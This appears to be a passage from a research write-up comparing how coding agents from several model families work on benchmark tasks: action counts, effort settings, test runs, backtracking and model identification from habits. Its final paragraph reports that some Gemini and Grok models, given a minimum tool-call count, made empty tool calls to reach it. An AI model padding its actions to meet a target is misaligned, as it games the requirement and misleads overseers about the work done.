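| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Extra high | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | High | 47.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 42.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | High | 33.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 47.6 |

The first three Opus models seem to take steadily fewer actions, but Opus 5 takes about as many as Opus 4.6. Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8, solving 96.6% of SWE-bench Verified compared with 88.8% in the harness of *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. The GPT and Opus rows aren't directly comparable because the effort settings differ.

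GPT-5.6 Sol takes few actions partly because it combines several operations in one action. On one task, it averaged 11.6 actions, but the parser found 4.6 exploring or reading operations, 4.6 test runs and 5.4 inspections of its changes. That makes 14.6 operations without counting edits, so some actions must have included more than one.

GPT-5.6 Sol did less checking than Opus 5. On a task from an astronomy project, Opus 5 averaged 69.8 actions and 9.2 test runs, compared with 20.2 actions and 3.6 test runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, after its last change to the code, Opus 5 ran the relevant tests, ran the whole test suite and then checked which files had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the relevant tests and stopped. Both models solved the task in all five runs, so the extra checks didn't affect the score, but they might matter on a task where the fix breaks something else.

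Raising the reasoning effort can change the count more than moving to a newer model does. GPT-5.5 took 19 more actions per task at extra-high effort than at medium, while the whole drop from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol was 12. One might expect a model that thinks more to act less, since it could work more out in its head, but Opus 4.8 in Claude Code also acted more at each higher setting:

| Effort | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
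|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per task | 31.3 | 35.5 | 39.8 | 54.4 |

Opus 4.8 took an average of 23 more actions at extra high effort than at low effort. Of these, 12.7 were exploring and reading, and three were changes to files. The number of test runs rose only from 4.7 to 5.4. The largest change was in how often the agent inspected its work after the final edit, which it did in 12.7% of runs at low effort and 66.8% at extra high.

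The added actions don't seem aimless. Badertdinov and Golubev counted the actions after an agent's last edit or passing test and found about six per run at both settings, although the estimate is imprecise. The shares of different actions also stay fairly steady, with reading at 23–25% at every effort level, so a table of shares alone would not show most of the effect of reasoning effort.

### Equal success with different habits

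A difference in behavior between two models might simply follow from one being better. To remove this explanation, Badertdinov and Golubev looked for pairs of models with nearly equal success. They found 60 pairs that used the same harness and whose solve rates differed by no more than one percentage point on at least 50 shared tasks. They compared each pair on six measures:

- the number of actions
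- the share spent exploring, searching and reading
- edits to files other than tests
- test runs
- consecutive repeats of the same failed action
- actions after the last edit or passing test

A measure counts as different if the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the models excludes zero. All 60 pairs differed on at least two measures, and 58 differed on at least three.

Agents vary from run to run, so some of these differences could be due to chance. As a control, the researchers compared each model with itself. They took four of its five runs on each task, randomly split them in half, and treated the halves as if they came from different models. They repeated this 100 times for each model in each pair.

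| Measures that differ | Model compared with itself | Two models with matched success |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.8% | 96.7% |

The 30.5% is about what chance would produce. Six independent measures, each with a 6% false-alarm rate, would give at least one false alarm 31% of the time. Three false alarms at once would be rare, so random variation can't explain the differences between models.

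The test detects only whether a difference exists, and with enough tasks it will detect even a small one. The parser may also misread one model's style of command more often than another's. Two models with the same overall solve rate may have solved different tasks, so one may have explored more because it succeeded on harder problems. The examples with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol avoid that last problem, but the researchers picked them as illustrations.

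A model's habits are even distinctive enough to identify it. Badertdinov and Golubev summarised how each of 111 configurations worked on half of the projects, using eight measures that left out success and the total number of actions. They then looked for the most similar summary among those from the other half. It belonged to the same configuration 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. Restricting the test to configurations in the generic harness gave almost the same result, so the harness isn't what gives them away. (The configurations didn't all have the same mix of tasks, which may have made the matching easier.)

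In a second test, 16 configurations did the same 111 tasks in five programming languages. Matching summaries from some of the languages to summaries from the others was 90.3% accurate overall, but 56.3% accurate with the least favourable division of the languages, so some habits evidently depend on the language.

### Differences between model families

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved 80.8% of SWE-bench Verified in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, a June 2026 study that now covers 153,990 trajectories from 38 models. They tested their work differently. Opus wrote and ran small tests from early on, then relied mainly on the project's existing tests towards the end. Gemini used its own tests at a steady rate for almost the whole run and used the project's tests only near the end.

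The models also differed in how often they undid progress. The researchers collected patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and, after each edit, measured how much of the closest patch was still missing from the agent's code. They counted an edit as backtracking if it increased that amount. Among the edits in successful runs that changed the amount, 14.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were backtracking, compared with 9.4% of Opus 4.6's and 1.3% of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 solved 80.2% of the tasks.

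Backtracking has little to do with ability. GPT-OSS 20B solved 59.8% of the tasks and backtracked in 1.2% of these edits, while Opus 5 solved 96.6% and backtracked in 9.0%. Backtracking can be useful. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed the bug with its first edit, then restored the original code to compare the results. The comparison led it to a second, unrelated bug, and its final version fixed both. But on another task, Gemini 3 Flash replaced its own correct fix with a more complicated one and failed.

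Backtracking is only partly stable across benchmarks, although the paper describes such habits as stable. On SWE-Bench-Pro, where fixes are larger and involve more files, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell to 1.7% and Opus 4.6's to 0.4%, slightly below GPT-5.4's 0.5%. Grok 4.2 had the highest rate there, at 5.9%. Agents usually edit one file at a time, so reversing one edit undoes less of a large fix.

Models also differ in when they write the fix. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 5's code was on average within 10% of a known fix after 37% of the run. Opus 4.6 took until 79% and GPT-5.4 until 84%. An early fix leaves more of the run for checking, which is consistent with Opus 5's long series of tests in the astronomy project. But writing the fix early isn't a reliable sign of a stronger model. Sonnet 4.5 also reached that point early, at 47%, and solved only 76.4% of the tasks.

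Liu and colleagues found similarities within model families outside programming too. Two models solving the same task used more similar combinations of tools if they came from the same company. GPT and Claude models made similar numbers of calls but differed in how they opened the materials and how much they relied on code. Models from the same company were less consistent in how they bundled their calls, and could differ widely.

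Comparisons of tool-call counts between model families also depend on the prompt. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* used a harness that gave Claude models a numerical target, such as at least 50 tool calls, because this made them investigate more and speculate less. Gemini and Grok models given the same instruction often made empty tool calls until they reached the number. The researchers then told those models to use tools as much as possible instead.
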